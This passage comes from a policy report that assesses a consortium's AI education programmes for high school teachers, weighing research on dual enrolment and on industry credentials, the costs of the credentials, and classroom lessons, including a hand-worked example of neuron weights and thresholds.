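Florida's entry rule allows a better test, because students just above and just below the 3.0 cut-off are very similar, but normally only those above it qualify. Speroni (2011), in *High School Dual Enrollment Programs*, used this rule to study two groups of Florida high school students and found no evidence that dual enrolment in general raised high school graduation, college enrolment or degree completion for students near the cut-off. Speroni also studied college algebra, which had a separate cut-off on a placement test. For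 students near that cut-off, taking the course raised college enrolment by about 16 percentage points and degree completion by about 23.

The estimates come from the early 2000s and apply only to students near each cut-off, but the difference between them suggests that the choice of course matters a great deal. College algebra is demanding, and many students need it for their degree. AI Thinking requires no earlier mathematics course and counts mainly towards AI programmes, so it would be a mistake to expect the same gains from it.

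A randomised study deals with self-selection more fully, because chance decides who gets the opportunity. *Dual-Credit Courses and the Road to College* (Hemelt, Schwartz and Dynarski, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a dual-credit mathematics course, carried out with Tennessee's education department. The researchers randomly chose which high schools would offer an advanced algebra course, which the schools' own teachers taught and which let students earn college credit through an exam. Students at those schools later took less remedial mathematics and more precalculus and Advanced Placement mathematics. But the trial found no effect on the overall share of students who went to college, and only limited signs of better results in college mathematics.

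The course led some students, especially those with middling mathematics results, to choose a four-year university over a two-year college. That may well have been good for them, but the same effect from AI Thinking would be awkward for AI Entry Pathways, which exists to bring students into community college AI degrees. A student who gained confidence from AI Thinking might go straight to a university, and the colleges would lose a recruit even though the course had helped the student. Miami Dade could keep some of these students with its own bachelor's degree in applied AI.

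Early colleges show what a much bigger change can do. These are small high schools, often on or near a college campus, where students take many college courses and may leave with an associate degree. When one has too many applicants, it can draw lots for the places. The winners and losers all wanted to attend, so on average they should be equally ambitious. Song and Zeiser (2019), in *Early College, Continued Success*, followed nearly 2,500 students who had entered lotteries for ten early colleges:

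| Outcome by six years after expected high school graduation | Won a place | Did not win |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in college | 84% | 77% |
| Completed any college degree or certificate | 45% | 34% |
| Completed an associate degree or certificate | 29% | 11% |
| Completed a bachelor's degree | 30% | 25% |

These are large effects, and the lottery makes them believable. But the students attended a school built around college, with years of support and several semesters' worth of credit. The figures measure the combined effect of all this on people who had chosen to apply. They can't show how much came from the college courses, let alone from any one course.

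Miami Dade's nearest equivalent is Miami Tech, a charter school on its Wolfson campus, where students can earn an associate degree in cloud computing or programming. A student who takes only AI Thinking at an ordinary high school is much more like the students in the Tennessee trial. On that evidence, the course might change which subjects students take next, but there is little reason to expect it to send many more of them to college. None of these studies tested an AI course, so the effect of one on students' choice of degree, which matters most to the consortium, is unknown.

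The consortium could find out some of this quite cheaply. Under Florida law, Miami Dade keeps dual enrolment students' scored final assessments for a year, so it could compare them with its own students' results on AI Thinking. The summer camps offer an even better opportunity. The college fills the places in order of application, which favours families who hear about the camp early. If it drew lots whenever a camp was oversubscribed, it could check a few years later whether the students who got in were more likely to study AI than those who didn't.

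## Courses that lead to industry credentials

NAAIC was offering industry credentials to high school teachers before it announced its expansion into high schools. In February 2026, three months before the news of the grant, it opened applications for 100 free places on two short AI courses from CompTIA. In July it added a longer CompTIA course and an academy run by Knowledge Pillars, a certification company in Utah. The consortium also lists Intel as a provider. The grant's abstract sets no standard for these credentials, so a certificate from a three-hour course could count as much as one from a demanding exam.

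### CompTIA's two short courses

CompTIA's *Free AI training and credentials available to high school teachers* lists 11 March as the application deadline. Accepted teachers could take both courses online at their own pace between 7 April and 29 May. NAAIC promised them support from a CompTIA-certified instructor, with guided sessions on teaching AI concepts to high school students and on using AI for lesson planning and grading.

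The first course, AI Essentials, is for people new to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Most learners finish it in two to three hours, according to CompTIA's *AI Essentials*. They learn what generative AI is, how to write prompts, how to check answers for made-up information and what sensitive data to keep out of a chatbot.

In the unit on prompts, learners practise stating a purpose, a context, a persona and constraints. A teacher might ask for a letter to parents about a museum trip (the purpose), explain that the bus leaves at 7 a.m. and students need a packed lunch (the context), tell the assistant to write as the school secretary (the persona), and set a limit of 150 words (the constraint). The teacher would then improve the draft through follow-up messages instead of starting again. Prompting is useful, but students who learned only this would know very little about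 how to build or test a model.

CompTIA's *AI Prompting Essentials* describes a second beginners' course of six to eight hours. Like the first, it covers prompts and checking AI output, then moves on to automating routine tasks. Academy Florida teaches the course, and the outline in its *CompTIA AI Prompting Training* includes AI agents and a unit on using AI as a tutor, coach or critic. That unit would probably be the easiest for a high school teacher to adapt for students.

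Together the two courses take 8 to 11 hours, or about an hour to an hour and a half a week over the training period. Each ends with a built-in assessment, which lasts 15 minutes for AI Essentials, according to CompTIA, and 30 minutes for AI Prompting Essentials, according to the training firm Intellectual Point. A learner who passes gets a Competency Certificate, or CompCert. CompTIA does not mention supervision and describes AI Essentials as "a training course, not a full certification exam". Its better-known certifications, such as A+ for IT support staff, require supervised exams.

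CompTIA also lets experienced users skip the AI Essentials lessons and go straight to the assessment. A teacher who already used ChatGPT every day could earn one of the two credentials in 15 minutes. The certificate still shows more than webinar attendance would, because the holder had to pass the assessment, but it certifies basic skill with an AI assistant rather than the ability to teach a class about AI.

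### The 50-hour course

The summer course, AI Fundamentals, takes much more time. Teachers had from 7 July to 7 September to complete at least 50 hours of material, or nearly six hours a week. CompTIA created the course, which requires no programming, mainly for first-year college students in non-technical subjects and sells it to colleges as a ready-made three-credit course.

The extra time allows more practice and a wider range of topics. According to CompTIA's *AI Fundamentals*, students learn a repeatable way to check AI output for accuracy and bias, how to use AI for writing and analysis within the rules on academic honesty, and how to break a task into steps that an AI agent can carry out under human control. They practise in CompTIA's own AI environment, where software marks the exercises. They don't need a ChatGPT account, which may appeal to schools. Students who pass the final assessment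 earn another CompCert.

A high school could plausibly teach AI Fundamentals as a one-semester course, whereas AI Essentials would fill less than a week of lessons. CompTIA only began selling AI Fundamentals in June 2026, so the July teachers were among its first users, and little was known about how well it worked, especially with 16-year-olds.

Neither CompTIA nor NAAIC appears to have published how many teachers applied to, finished or passed either programme. Both programmes ended months ago, and their built-in assessments should make passes easy to count.

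### Knowledge Pillars' three certifications

The academy from Knowledge Pillars (2026) is more technical. It offered selected teachers free access to three certifications: AI Industry Acceleration Specialist, Coding in AI Specialist and AI Business Implementation Practitioner. Together they cover the basics of AI, responsible use, using AI in a company's everyday work, and writing AI programs in Python, including the ideas behind training a model. The company does not list what each certification covers, but the Python material is presumably in the coding one.

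The teacher training ran from 21 July to 23 August, according to MeriTalk SLG. Teachers got a live welcome session, self-paced materials, advice on preparing for the exams and help using the content in class. Knowledge Pillars invited teachers of computer science, business, robotics and other career subjects, including those still preparing to teach these subjects.

Knowledge Pillars' exams seem to test more than CompTIA's short assessments do. WordCamp Asia's *Knowledge Pillars Education Inc*, a company profile, describes web-based exams in which candidates complete tasks in real software. In the company's ordinary Python exam, for example, candidates work in a live coding environment and must handle files, data structures, loops, functions and errors, according to OpenEd's *Python Coding Specialist Certification Exam*. One task might be to write a function that reads a list of marks from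 a file and still works if a mark is missing, which would be hard to learn in an afternoon.

That exam is for students with at least 150 hours of Python experience. If the AI coding exam calls for similar experience, a business teacher who had never programmed would have needed about 32 hours of practice a week to be ready by 23 August, while a computer science teacher might have needed only to revise. Teachers who could already code are therefore likely to earn most of the coding certifications, and the academy would have taught them less than the certificates suggest.

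Knowledge Pillars has not published the pass mark for its AI exams, whether anyone supervises them, or how many teachers applied and passed.

### What Intel offers schools

Of the six providers that MeriTalk SLG names, Intel is the only one listed without a course, dates or credential.

Intel offers AI learning resources for grades 3 to 12 (roughly ages 8 to 18), according to ORISE, an education and research institute of the US Department of Energy. They cover generative AI, machine learning, computer vision (software that interprets images), ethics and bias, and the stages of an AI project. A separate programme for teachers has more than 100 lesson plans that bring AI into other subjects. A high school teacher in the consortium's programme would probably use some of this material, but NAAIC hasn't confirmed it.

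The consortium already offers Intel's larger collection, AI for Workforce, to college faculty. Intel's *AI Education Workforce Program in the US* lists it at over 700 hours, not 1,000. Colleges use it to build their own certificates, so students earn their credential from the college. Intel's description includes no certificate for high school teachers. Unless the company has announced one elsewhere, its contribution is better understood as teaching material than as a route to a credential.

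### Who pays after the free training

Schools may have to pay if they want students to take the courses that teachers took for free.

| Course | Time needed | How the learner earns the credential | List price per learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompTIA AI Essentials | 2–3 hours | 15-minute assessment | $99 in August 2025 |
| CompTIA AI Prompting Essentials | 6–8 hours | 30-minute assessment | $99 in August 2025 |
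| CompTIA AI Fundamentals | 50–56 hours | Assessment built into the course | $99 |
| Knowledge Pillars AI certifications | Academy of under five weeks | Exams | Not published |
| Intel school resources | Not published | No teacher credential announced | Not published |

The 2025 prices come from GIXtools' *CompTIA unveils AI prompting certification*. Live instruction costs much more. CT State, Connecticut's community college, charges $600 for a class, according to its listing *CompTIA AI Essentials*, and Academy Florida charges $695 for a one-day class on prompting. A school with a trained teacher would need to buy only the licences, and AI Fundamentals provides about 20 times as many hours as AI Essentials for the same price.

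At the list price, AI Fundamentals would cost $2,475 for a class of 25, about five times what NSF is spending on each teacher through the 2026 grant. CompTIA gives up at most $99 for a teacher's free place, and probably much less, because adding a user to an online course costs very little. CompTIA would recover the $99 if one student later bought the course.

Knowledge Pillars wants students to get certified as well as teachers, and says in its announcement that the academy will help teachers bring "applied AI learning and certification into high school courses for their students". It has not published fees for the AI exams, but its Python products suggest how it might sell them. OpenEd's *Python Coding Specialist Bundle (Curriculum, Lab & Certification Exam)* offers students in grades 8 to 12 the lessons, practice and exam in one discounted package. Intel has a different interest because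 it makes processors for personal computers. Its help for school systems includes advice on building their AI infrastructure around "AI PCs".

Taxpayers could pay twice, first for NAAIC to recruit and support the teachers and then for school districts to buy the products those teachers know. The consortium is also adding sellers. In April 2026 it held an information session with EC-Council, a cybersecurity certification company, about four more AI certifications. None of this is improper, but because the consortium depends on companies for free courses, it has little reason to tell schools they could do without the paid ones.

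Schools don't have to buy anything. A teacher could take CompTIA's free course and then teach with free lessons from the consortium's other partners. But the companies can reasonably claim to save schools work. CompTIA's *AI Courses Academics* tells colleges they don't need to build an AI curriculum from scratch, and the company says it updates its AI courses roughly every two weeks. Few colleges could match that, especially when changes to a programme need state approval. CompTIA's courses are also neutral between AI suppliers, so they suit a general class better than a course about one company's chatbot.

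CompTIA's name is a weaker argument for the CompCert. The company has awarded more than four million certifications, and many IT managers will recognise it, but it built that reputation largely on long, supervised exams. An employer who sees "CompTIA" on an application may assume that a CompCert is similar, and so be misled as much as informed. The name should help applicants less once employers learn the difference.

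Texas began counting industry credentials in its school ratings in 2017, and since 2019 it has paid schools bonuses that credentials can help them earn. According to *Weighing the Value of Industry-Based Certifications against Their Costs*, an article from the National Association of State Boards of Education, students there earned over 800,000 certifications between 2017 and 2023, and the state spent more than $20 million on exam fees. That averages about $25 per certification, a quarter of CompTIA's $99 list price, which covers a course as well as a test. Teachers told the researchers that districts would not pay for a credential unless it was on the state's approved list. CompTIA and Knowledge Pillars did not say in their announcements which states' lists include their AI credentials.

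### What credentials did for students in Texas

The best evidence on whether such credentials help students also comes from Texas. *How Attaining Industry-Recognized Credentials in High School Shapes Education and Employment Outcomes* (Giani, 2022) used state records on more than a million students who graduated from high school between 2017 and 2019. About 6% had earned an industry credential. Giani compared them with graduates who had similar backgrounds, grades and courses but no credential.

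Credential holders were hardly more likely to have a job in their first year after school, but those with jobs earned about 9% more. Among those who did not go to college, the difference was 12.6%, or roughly $1,000 a year. Pay was still very low, and the typical graduate with neither a credential nor a college place earned only $8,129. As with dual enrolment, part of the difference may come from students' motivation, and Giani warns that the estimates may be too high.

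The figures on choice of degree are more encouraging for the consortium. Among students who went to college, 30% of those with an IT credential chose an IT subject, compared with 3% of those without any credential. Some of the gap must come from students who took the credential because they had already decided on IT. Even so, the link was much stronger than in most other fields. Less than a quarter of all credential holders at college were studying the subject of their credential.

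A larger study makes the picture less favourable. Sultana, Andrews and Giani (2026), in *Cheapskin Effects?*, followed about 1.7 million Texas graduates from the classes of 2017 to 2022 until the end of 2023. They allowed for students' high school courses, later qualifications and college workload, and again found that credential holders earned about 9% more on average. The benefit depended on whether the credential matched the subject in which the student had taken at least three career courses:

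| Credential | Share of holders | Chance of having a job in a given quarter | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the student's main career subject | One third | 1.3 percentage points higher | 14.7% higher |
| Did not match | Two thirds | 0.5 points lower | No clear difference |

The average gain of 9% is probably too high. When Sultana and colleagues split the same students by family income, they found a gain of about 4% for both low-income students and everyone else, so the overall average should also be about 4%. The 9% estimate used fewer observations, which may explain the difference. Sultana and colleagues also mention a 27% gain for matched credentials, apparently by attributing the whole 9% to a third of the holders, but their direct estimate of 14.7% is safer.

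They found that students with IT credentials were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have a job in a given quarter than students without credentials, and earned 28% less. The difference in employment can account for almost all of the earnings gap, even if the credential doesn't lower the pay of people who work. The researchers compared the logarithm of earnings and counted a quarter with no recorded pay as about zero. For people in work, the logarithm averages about 8.4, so a 3.2-point fall in employment lowers the overall average by about 0.27 (0.032 × 8.4), close to the estimated loss of 0.28.

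Nearly all of the apparent loss therefore comes from people with no recorded job in Texas. Some may have been unemployed, but others may have been self-employed, working in another state or too busy with college to take a job. The last explanation fits the 2022 study, in which students with IT credentials did well on a measure that counted college enrolment as a success. A credential that leads students to college instead of immediate work would serve the consortium's aim of getting more students to start AI degrees.

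Neither study can show that the credentials caused these differences, and both use the same state's records and share an author. They cover only students who left school by 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so none of the credentials was in generative AI. The finding about matching is still the most useful one for NAAIC, because it suggests that an AI certificate would be worth more at the end of several computing courses than as an extra in a business class. NAAIC's first programme with CompTIA did the opposite by adding AI to existing classes.

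Texas is another cautionary example. The share of graduates with a credential rose from 3% in 2017 to 33% in 2023. According to the NASBE article, the share of credentials unrelated to students' courses also rose, from 57% in 2017 to 73% in 2022. The two most popular credentials, in Microsoft Word and floral skills, had no significant link to any of the outcomes the researchers measured. The researchers suspect that schools were choosing easy credentials to improve their ratings and funding.

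They also visited seven high schools. Students liked the certificates and thought they would stand out on applications. Teachers were more doubtful, saying that exam preparation took time from practical projects, few certificates impressed employers, and they felt obliged to "sugarcoat" the certificates' value when talking to students. Some teachers had lists of students they were responsible for certifying by the end of the year.

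NAAIC's programme has no such bonuses, but it could develop a milder version of the same problem. If the consortium reports how many credentials its teachers earn, it could raise the total most quickly by steering them towards AI Essentials. A teacher who passed CompTIA's two short assessments would add more to the count than one who passed the Python-based exam.

### Employers and the shelf life of prompting lessons

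CompTIA's evidence of demand comes from its own surveys. In January 2026 it reported that 94% of organisations were at least somewhat likely to pay for AI training for their staff that year. A November 2025 survey found that 34% of companies required such training. Both figures concern people who already have jobs, so they don't show that a manager choosing between two school leavers would prefer the one with a CompCert. An employer that plans to train its own staff might care less about what a recruit learned in a three-hour course.

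Some employers appear to take certificates seriously. Sultana and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have dropped degree requirements for many jobs, often replacing them with certifications they developed themselves. But those companies chose certificates for particular jobs, and a general certificate in using chatbots is closer to one in Microsoft Word. In the foreword to Giani's study, the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, calls Microsoft Office certificates "nice to have" because employers seldom ask for proof that applicants can use common software. Employers may also see little need for proof of prompting skills as more people learn them by using AI every day. Neither CompTIA nor Knowledge Pillars appears to have published any evidence from 2025 or 2026 that its AI certificates help people get hired.

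The certificates may also become outdated quickly. At one update every two weeks, CompTIA would have revised AI Essentials about 13 times between the end of the first teachers' course in May 2026 and the end of November. The course took six hours in August 2025 and now takes less than half that. CompTIA nevertheless lists prompting among the "durable skills" it teaches.

Both can be partly true. Advice to check an answer against another source, or to keep students' names out of a chatbot, should stay useful for years. Advice about personas and the wording of requests depends more on current models, and it matters less as models get better at interpreting requests. Frequent updates don't show how fast each lesson goes out of date, since CompTIA may only be replacing examples. But a teacher who builds a unit around prompt formulas will probably have to rewrite it sooner than one who builds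 it around checking answers.

One summer of free training doesn't cover later rewrites of the lessons. CompTIA normally gives learners 12 months of access to AI Essentials from activation. On those terms, a teacher who started in April 2026 would lose access to the updated lessons in April 2027, before their second school year of teaching the material.

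## Courses that supply AI lessons

Three more of NAAIC's partners train high school teachers to use ready-made lessons: Day of AI, a non-profit that began at MIT; aiEDU, another non-profit; and AI4K12, a project of two computing associations. MeriTalk SLG lists credentials for the CompTIA and Knowledge Pillars courses but none for these three. The value of each course depends largely on the lessons it supplies, which have quite different aims.

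### Three meanings of "AI education"

AI education can mean teaching students to use AI tools, to judge what the tools produce and how they affect people, or to understand how they work. For example, a chatbot might summarise a newspaper article and include a quotation that the article doesn't contain. A student who has learned to use AI might ask for a new summary that cites the paragraph each quotation came from. A student who has learned to judge AI would check the quotation against the article, and might wonder what happens when a newsroom doesn't check. A student who knows how the model works could explain that it generates likely sequences of words, which can include quotations that aren't real.

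Day of AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2025) defines AI literacy as the ability to "understand, use, and critically evaluate AI technologies". These skills overlap, but people can have one without the others. Many people write good prompts without knowing what a neural network is, and a student could work out an artificial neuron's output by hand and still believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

CompTIA's two short courses mostly teach students how to use AI. The consortium wants more students to start AI degrees, and lessons on how AI works are probably the best preparation for that because they introduce what students would study. Lessons on judging AI would help far more people, including students who never take another computing course.

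### Day of AI's ready-made units

Researchers at MIT RAISE, the university's programme for AI education, created Day of AI in 2021 with the i2 Learning Foundation. Day of AI became an independent non-profit in August 2024 and still works with MIT, according to its *About Us* page. When it launched a national campaign in September 2025, Day of AI (2025) named the Vertex Foundation, the software company MathWorks and the musician will.i.am's foundation among the supporters.

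Day of AI offered "curriculum deep dives" for NAAIC on 28 and 29 July and on 11 and 12 August 2026. MeriTalk SLG describes them as eight-hour virtual sessions, which could mean eight hours a day or eight hours over each pair of days. The second is more likely, because an older version of Day of AI's *Professional Development* page advertised a similar two-day online institute that lasted six hours in total.

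The current version of Day of AI's *Professional Development* describes a deep dive as a hands-on walkthrough of lessons and extensions but gives no hourly timetable. Eight hours would be enough to try a whole unit. For example, the six lessons in Day of AI's *AI Foundations for High School* together take three to four hours in class, so teachers could do every activity as students would and have at least four hours left to discuss how to adapt them.

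One lesson they could take back is "Inside a Neural Network", a 45-minute lesson from the high school unit in Day of AI's *How Do Machines Learn?*. A neural network is a computer model made of many connected units, called nodes or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Students act as nodes in the input layer, which receives the data, a hidden layer, which processes it, or the output layer, which gives the answer. They pass information forward, see how a mistake leads to adjustments, and learn that training strengthens some connections.

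A class might pretend to identify animals, for instance. Students in the first row would hold cards describing ears, whiskers and a tail. Those in the second row would combine the clues, and one student at the end would say "cat" or "dog". If the answer was wrong, the class would give some cards more weight and others less. Teachers can add an exercise with Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that lets students train a simple image model in a web browser.

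The previous lesson compares supervised and unsupervised learning with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through rewards for good results. The next lesson takes 30 minutes and covers bias. A teacher could teach all three lessons in two hours of class time without needing to program.

Day of AI's *AI for High School* covers the effects of AI in more depth. Its five lessons take up to five hours and follow a fictional case about airport security. Students train a simplified facial recognition model and see how a picture of a face becomes a pattern of numbers. They then consider who benefits from such a system and who might be harmed, and argue the positions of different groups in a debate. The course mainly teaches students to judge AI and to know how it works. It combines these aims well, because a student who has watched a model fail on an unfamiliar face can use that example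 when arguing whether an airport should rely on it. Day of AI has other workshops on using AI tools.

On 19 August, a week after the last deep dive, Day of AI (2026) launched a new grade-by-grade curriculum from pre-kindergarten to the end of high school. The trainers may have used the new lessons early, but teachers who learned the older ones may find that they no longer match the website. Those teachers can still keep and adapt the older lessons, because Day of AI allows free non-commercial use of its materials.

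### What teachers report about Day of AI

Day of AI's published evaluations rely on teachers' accounts. The 2023 evaluation drew on interviews with 17 educators who had taught the materials and a survey of 265 people who had registered for them. *Establishing AI Literacy before Adopting AI* (2024) gives the same two numbers for 2022–23, so it almost certainly reports the same survey and shouldn't count as separate evidence. The curriculum's own designers ran another study, *Day of AI* (2024), with 108 teachers who had taught the lessons to more than 7,000 students. For 2025, Day of AI surveyed 433 educators and interviewed ten. Day of AI (2026) also gives results from teacher training in Brazil.

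| Evaluation | Who took part | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of AI, 2022–23 | 265 survey respondents, 190 of them teachers; 17 interviews | Educators' views of the materials and of what they and their students learned | Almost all praised the materials; educators and students reportedly gained knowledge |
| *Day of AI*, by the designers | 108 teachers from over 20 countries | Teachers' views of their support and ratings of students' engagement and learning | Positive |
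| Day of AI, 2025 | 433 educators; 10 interviews | Educators' feedback | "Overwhelmingly positive" |
| Day of AI, Brazil | Teachers, number not given | Teachers' confidence in their AI literacy | 41% confident before, 92% after |
| Day of AI, online course on generative AI | Survey respondents, number not given | Teachers' confidence in using generative AI at work | 41% confident before, 77% after |

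The last two results measure only teachers' confidence. Confidence is still useful, since a teacher who is afraid of the subject may never try the lesson. But it can rise without much understanding, for example if a trainer tells teachers that a neural network works like a brain and they come away believing they can explain neural networks.

The ratings of students' learning are closer to what matters, but a teacher can easily mistake a lively lesson for an effective one. Students probably enjoy pretending to be a neural network for 45 minutes. A short test a month later would be a better measure than their teacher's impression of whether they could explain what had changed during "training". Surveys may also miss teachers who gave up on the materials, because they have less reason to reply.

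In its 2025 announcement, Day of AI claimed that students had shown "measurable gains in AI understanding and agency". The surveys in the table support the weaker claim that many teachers who used the lessons liked them and thought their students had learned something. The surveys don't show how much students learned, but the teachers' responses are a good reason to try the lessons, particularly as they are free.

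### aiEDU's short lessons for any subject

Education Week (2024) reported that aiEDU was receiving Google money to help bring AI lessons to rural and Indigenous communities, and aiEDU (2026) announced in June that Google.org had renewed its support for several years. Google.org also funds NAAIC, so it supports both the consortium and one of its suppliers. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has given aiEDU $750,000.

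The course for NAAIC is called Strategies for Teaching AI Readiness. The first group, with room for up to 75 teachers, began on 4 August 2026. They attended five online evening sessions, on Tuesdays or Thursdays, and were to try aiEDU's lessons in their own classrooms between sessions. They also reviewed one another's work and wrote plans for using the lessons. A second group was due to start on 24 September. If it was the same size, the two groups together could train 150 teachers, a quarter of the number promised in the NSF grant.

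Trying a lesson between sessions is a sensible way to learn to teach it, because teachers can discuss what went wrong at the next session. Some of the first group would have found this hard, though, because many American schools don't reopen until late August or after Labor Day, and the group's sessions ended on 1 September if they were weekly. The September group had students to teach from the start.

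aiEDU offers "AI Snapshots", short warm-up activities for the start of a lesson. For the 2025–26 school year it combined them with exercises from Quill.org, a non-profit that teaches writing. In each of the 21 modules, students in grades 8 to 12 spend ten minutes on an AI warm-up and 15 minutes reading and writing about a text. All 21 would take less than nine hours, spread over a year of English or science classes.

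A newer set of Snapshots, released in October 2026, teaches students that they can check AI output the way historians check a source. A history teacher might put a chatbot's account of a Civil War battle on the board and ask where its claims came from, whether another source agrees, and what it leaves out. The class could then look up one claim together.

Most of the Snapshots material belongs under judging AI and using it responsibly. It fits into existing classes, so a teacher can spend ten minutes on it without a new course, a computer lab or the principal's permission. There is also good reason to teach students to check AI within a subject. A Colorado science teacher in one of aiEDU's other programmes said that students need enough subject knowledge to "catch a wrong answer", and skill with prompts can't replace that knowledge. But ten minutes is too short to explain how a model works,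 and a student whose only AI education came from Snapshots would arrive at a community college with little preparation for a machine learning course.

aiEDU's longer Trailblazer Fellowship gives some idea of how many teachers finish a programme like this. About 150 began it in spring 2026 and 122 earned a certificate of completion, roughly four in five. Those teachers had applied for a competitive programme and received $875 each. aiEDU mentions no payment for the NAAIC course, so its completion rate may well be lower, although five evenings are easier to fit in than the fellowship's ten weeks.

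The main numbers in aiEDU's 2025 impact report are 19,300 educators and 1.15 million students, about 60 students per educator. Like the consortium's own totals, these figures count people reached. In January 2026 aiEDU announced a partnership with ETS, a large testing organisation, that includes research and measurement. If the partnership produces a test of whether students can spot a false claim in an AI answer, and teachers give it before and after the lessons, the results would be much better evidence than these counts.

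### AI4K12 and its five big ideas

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Computer Science Teachers Association sponsor AI4K12, which began in 2018 and has had NSF funding since 2019. Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist David Touretzky led the founding group of four. In Government Technology's *Advisory Group Promotes 5 Big Ideas in AI for K-12 Schools*, Touretzky gives much of the credit to the school teachers and teacher trainers who joined later.

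The project's best-known work is a list of five "big ideas" that every student should learn about. A phone's voice assistant can illustrate all of them. Imagine that someone asks it for the nearest pharmacy:

| Big idea | What it covers | In the voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How computers get information from sensors | Software turns the sound of the question into words |
| Representation and reasoning | How computers store information about the world and draw conclusions from it | A program uses a map to compare routes |
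| Learning | How computers improve from data | Engineers trained the speech software on many recordings |
| Natural interaction | What computers need in order to deal with people | The assistant has to allow for the fact that the person probably wants a pharmacy that is open |
| Societal impact | How AI helps and harms people | The software may misunderstand people whose accents were rare in the recordings |

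The first four ideas are mostly about how AI works, and the fifth is about judging its effects. The list predates ChatGPT, so it isn't surprising that it has no separate heading for practical skill with AI tools.

AI4K12's *Grade Band Progression Charts* list what students should know and be able to do for each big idea in kindergarten to grade 2, grades 3 to 5, grades 6 to 8 and grades 9 to 12. Everyday AI, a set of classroom lessons, quotes guideline 3-A-i for grades 6 to 8, under which students should contrast how humans learn with how machine learning systems operate. The 3 in the code stands for the third big idea, learning, and the rest identifies the topic within it.

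The charts are still drafts open for public comment, and AI4K12 released the ones for perception and learning in 2020. CSTA and AI4K12 published *AI Learning Priorities for All K-12 Students* in 2025. AI4K12 intends its guidelines to help states and publishers write their own standards and lessons, so schools don't have to follow them. A high school teacher therefore can't assume that a class has covered the material for grades 6 to 8, and a lesson designed for 12-year-olds may be the right place to start.

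AI4K12's course for the consortium, AI Under the Hood, runs from 15 September to 15 December 2026 and covers neural networks, generative AI and hands-on projects. It is the NAAIC course most clearly about how AI works. MeriTalk SLG gives no weekly timetable or number of hours, so it is unclear how demanding the 13 weeks will be.

Touretzky's published lessons are the best available guide to what the teachers might bring back, though AI4K12 has not confirmed which ones the course uses. *Neural Networks in Middle School* (Touretzky, Chen and Pawar, 2024) describes Neuron Sandbox, a free website where students set the numbers inside a single artificial neuron. In one exercise, students work on the question "Can I make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich?" They fill in a table with the right answer for every combination of ingredients, then look for numbers that make the neuron produce those answers.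 The site shows each step of the calculation and marks the rows that are still wrong.

### A neuron worked by hand

A teacher could do the same exercise on a whiteboard. The neuron has two inputs. The first is 1 if there is peanut butter in the kitchen and 0 if there isn't, and the second does the same for jelly. Each input has a weight that sets how much it counts. Here both weights are 0.6. Students multiply each input by its weight and add the results to get the neuron's total. If the total is greater than a set threshold, the neuron "fires", meaning it outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

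| Peanut butter | Jelly | Total | Fires with a threshold of 1? | Fires with a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 1, the neuron fires only when both ingredients are present, which is the rule for a sandwich. With a threshold of 0.5, either ingredient is enough, which might be the rule for having something to put on toast. The same weights therefore produce the logical rule AND at the first threshold and OR at the second.

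Touretzky and colleagues warn teachers that using rounder numbers can confuse students. If both weights and the threshold are 1, the neuron follows the AND rule only if the total must exceed the threshold. A student who reads this as "at least 1" will get the OR rule instead. They admit that this confused them too, and recommend thresholds that the total can never equal, such as 0.5 and 1.5.

Different weights let some inputs count more than others. In another of their examples, John can have dessert if he has eaten his vegetables, finished his milk and cleared the table, or if the dessert is healthy. Weights of 1 for each chore and 3 for a healthy dessert, with a threshold of 2.5, give the right answer in every case. Two chores add up to 2, which is below the threshold, while all three chores or a healthy dessert alone give at least 3.

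In a real network a learning algorithm sets these numbers, using examples with known answers. For one neuron, a class can do this by hand:

1. Give the neuron an example and work out its output.
2. If the output is right, change nothing.
3. If the neuron should have fired but didn't, add a small amount to the weight of each input that was 1, and take the same amount off the threshold.
4. If it fired when it shouldn't have, subtract from those weights and raise the threshold.
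5. Repeat until every answer is right.

Suppose the class wants to retrain the sandwich neuron to follow the toast rule, changing the numbers by 0.2 each time. It starts with two weights of 0.6 and a threshold of 1. Peanut butter alone gives 0.6, so the neuron doesn't fire, but under the toast rule it should. The class raises the peanut butter weight to 0.8 and lowers the threshold to 0.8. Jelly alone gives 0.6, which is below the new threshold, so the class raises the jelly weight to 0.8 and lowers the threshold to 0.6. Now either ingredient alone gives 0.8, and the neuron fires. Both together give 1.6 and neither gives 0, so all four answers are right after two corrections.

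Touretzky and colleagues used this method in "Can I pet this?", an exercise in an AI course for Georgia middle schools. Students see how a neuron learns to use a list of features to classify animals as safe or unsafe to pet.

High school students can learn what a single neuron can't do. Suppose a neuron must fire only when a slice of toast has exactly one of two spreads. It must stay off when there is no spread, so its threshold can't be below 0. It must fire for each spread alone, so each weight must be greater than the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights is also greater than the threshold, so no choice of numbers can keep the neuron from firing when both spreads are there.

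Students who know some algebra can see the same thing on a graph. They plot the four combinations as the corners of a square and draw the line 0.6x + 0.6y = 1, which separates the corner for "both" from the other three. For the fussy eater, no single straight line separates the two "exactly one" corners from the other two.

Three neurons can solve the problem. The toast neuron fires if there is at least one spread, and the sandwich neuron fires if there are both. A third neuron takes their outputs as inputs, with weights of 1 for the toast neuron and −1 for the sandwich neuron, and has a threshold of 0.5. It fires with one spread, when its total is 1, but not with both, when its total is 1 − 1 = 0. Working through this example lets students see for themselves why networks need more than one layer.

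Training a network with several layers is harder because any of its weights could have contributed to a wrong answer. The usual method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight to reduce the error. This doesn't work with neurons that are either on or off, since a small change usually makes no difference to their output, so modern networks use neurons whose output can rise gradually. Touretzky and colleagues suggest that students in the last two years of high school try backpropagation in TensorFlow Playground, a website where they can watch a small network train. *Guess My Passcode*, from Model AI Assignments, teaches younger students the basic idea through a game in which they use feedback to guess a teacher's passcode.

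### Is one neuron a good place to start?

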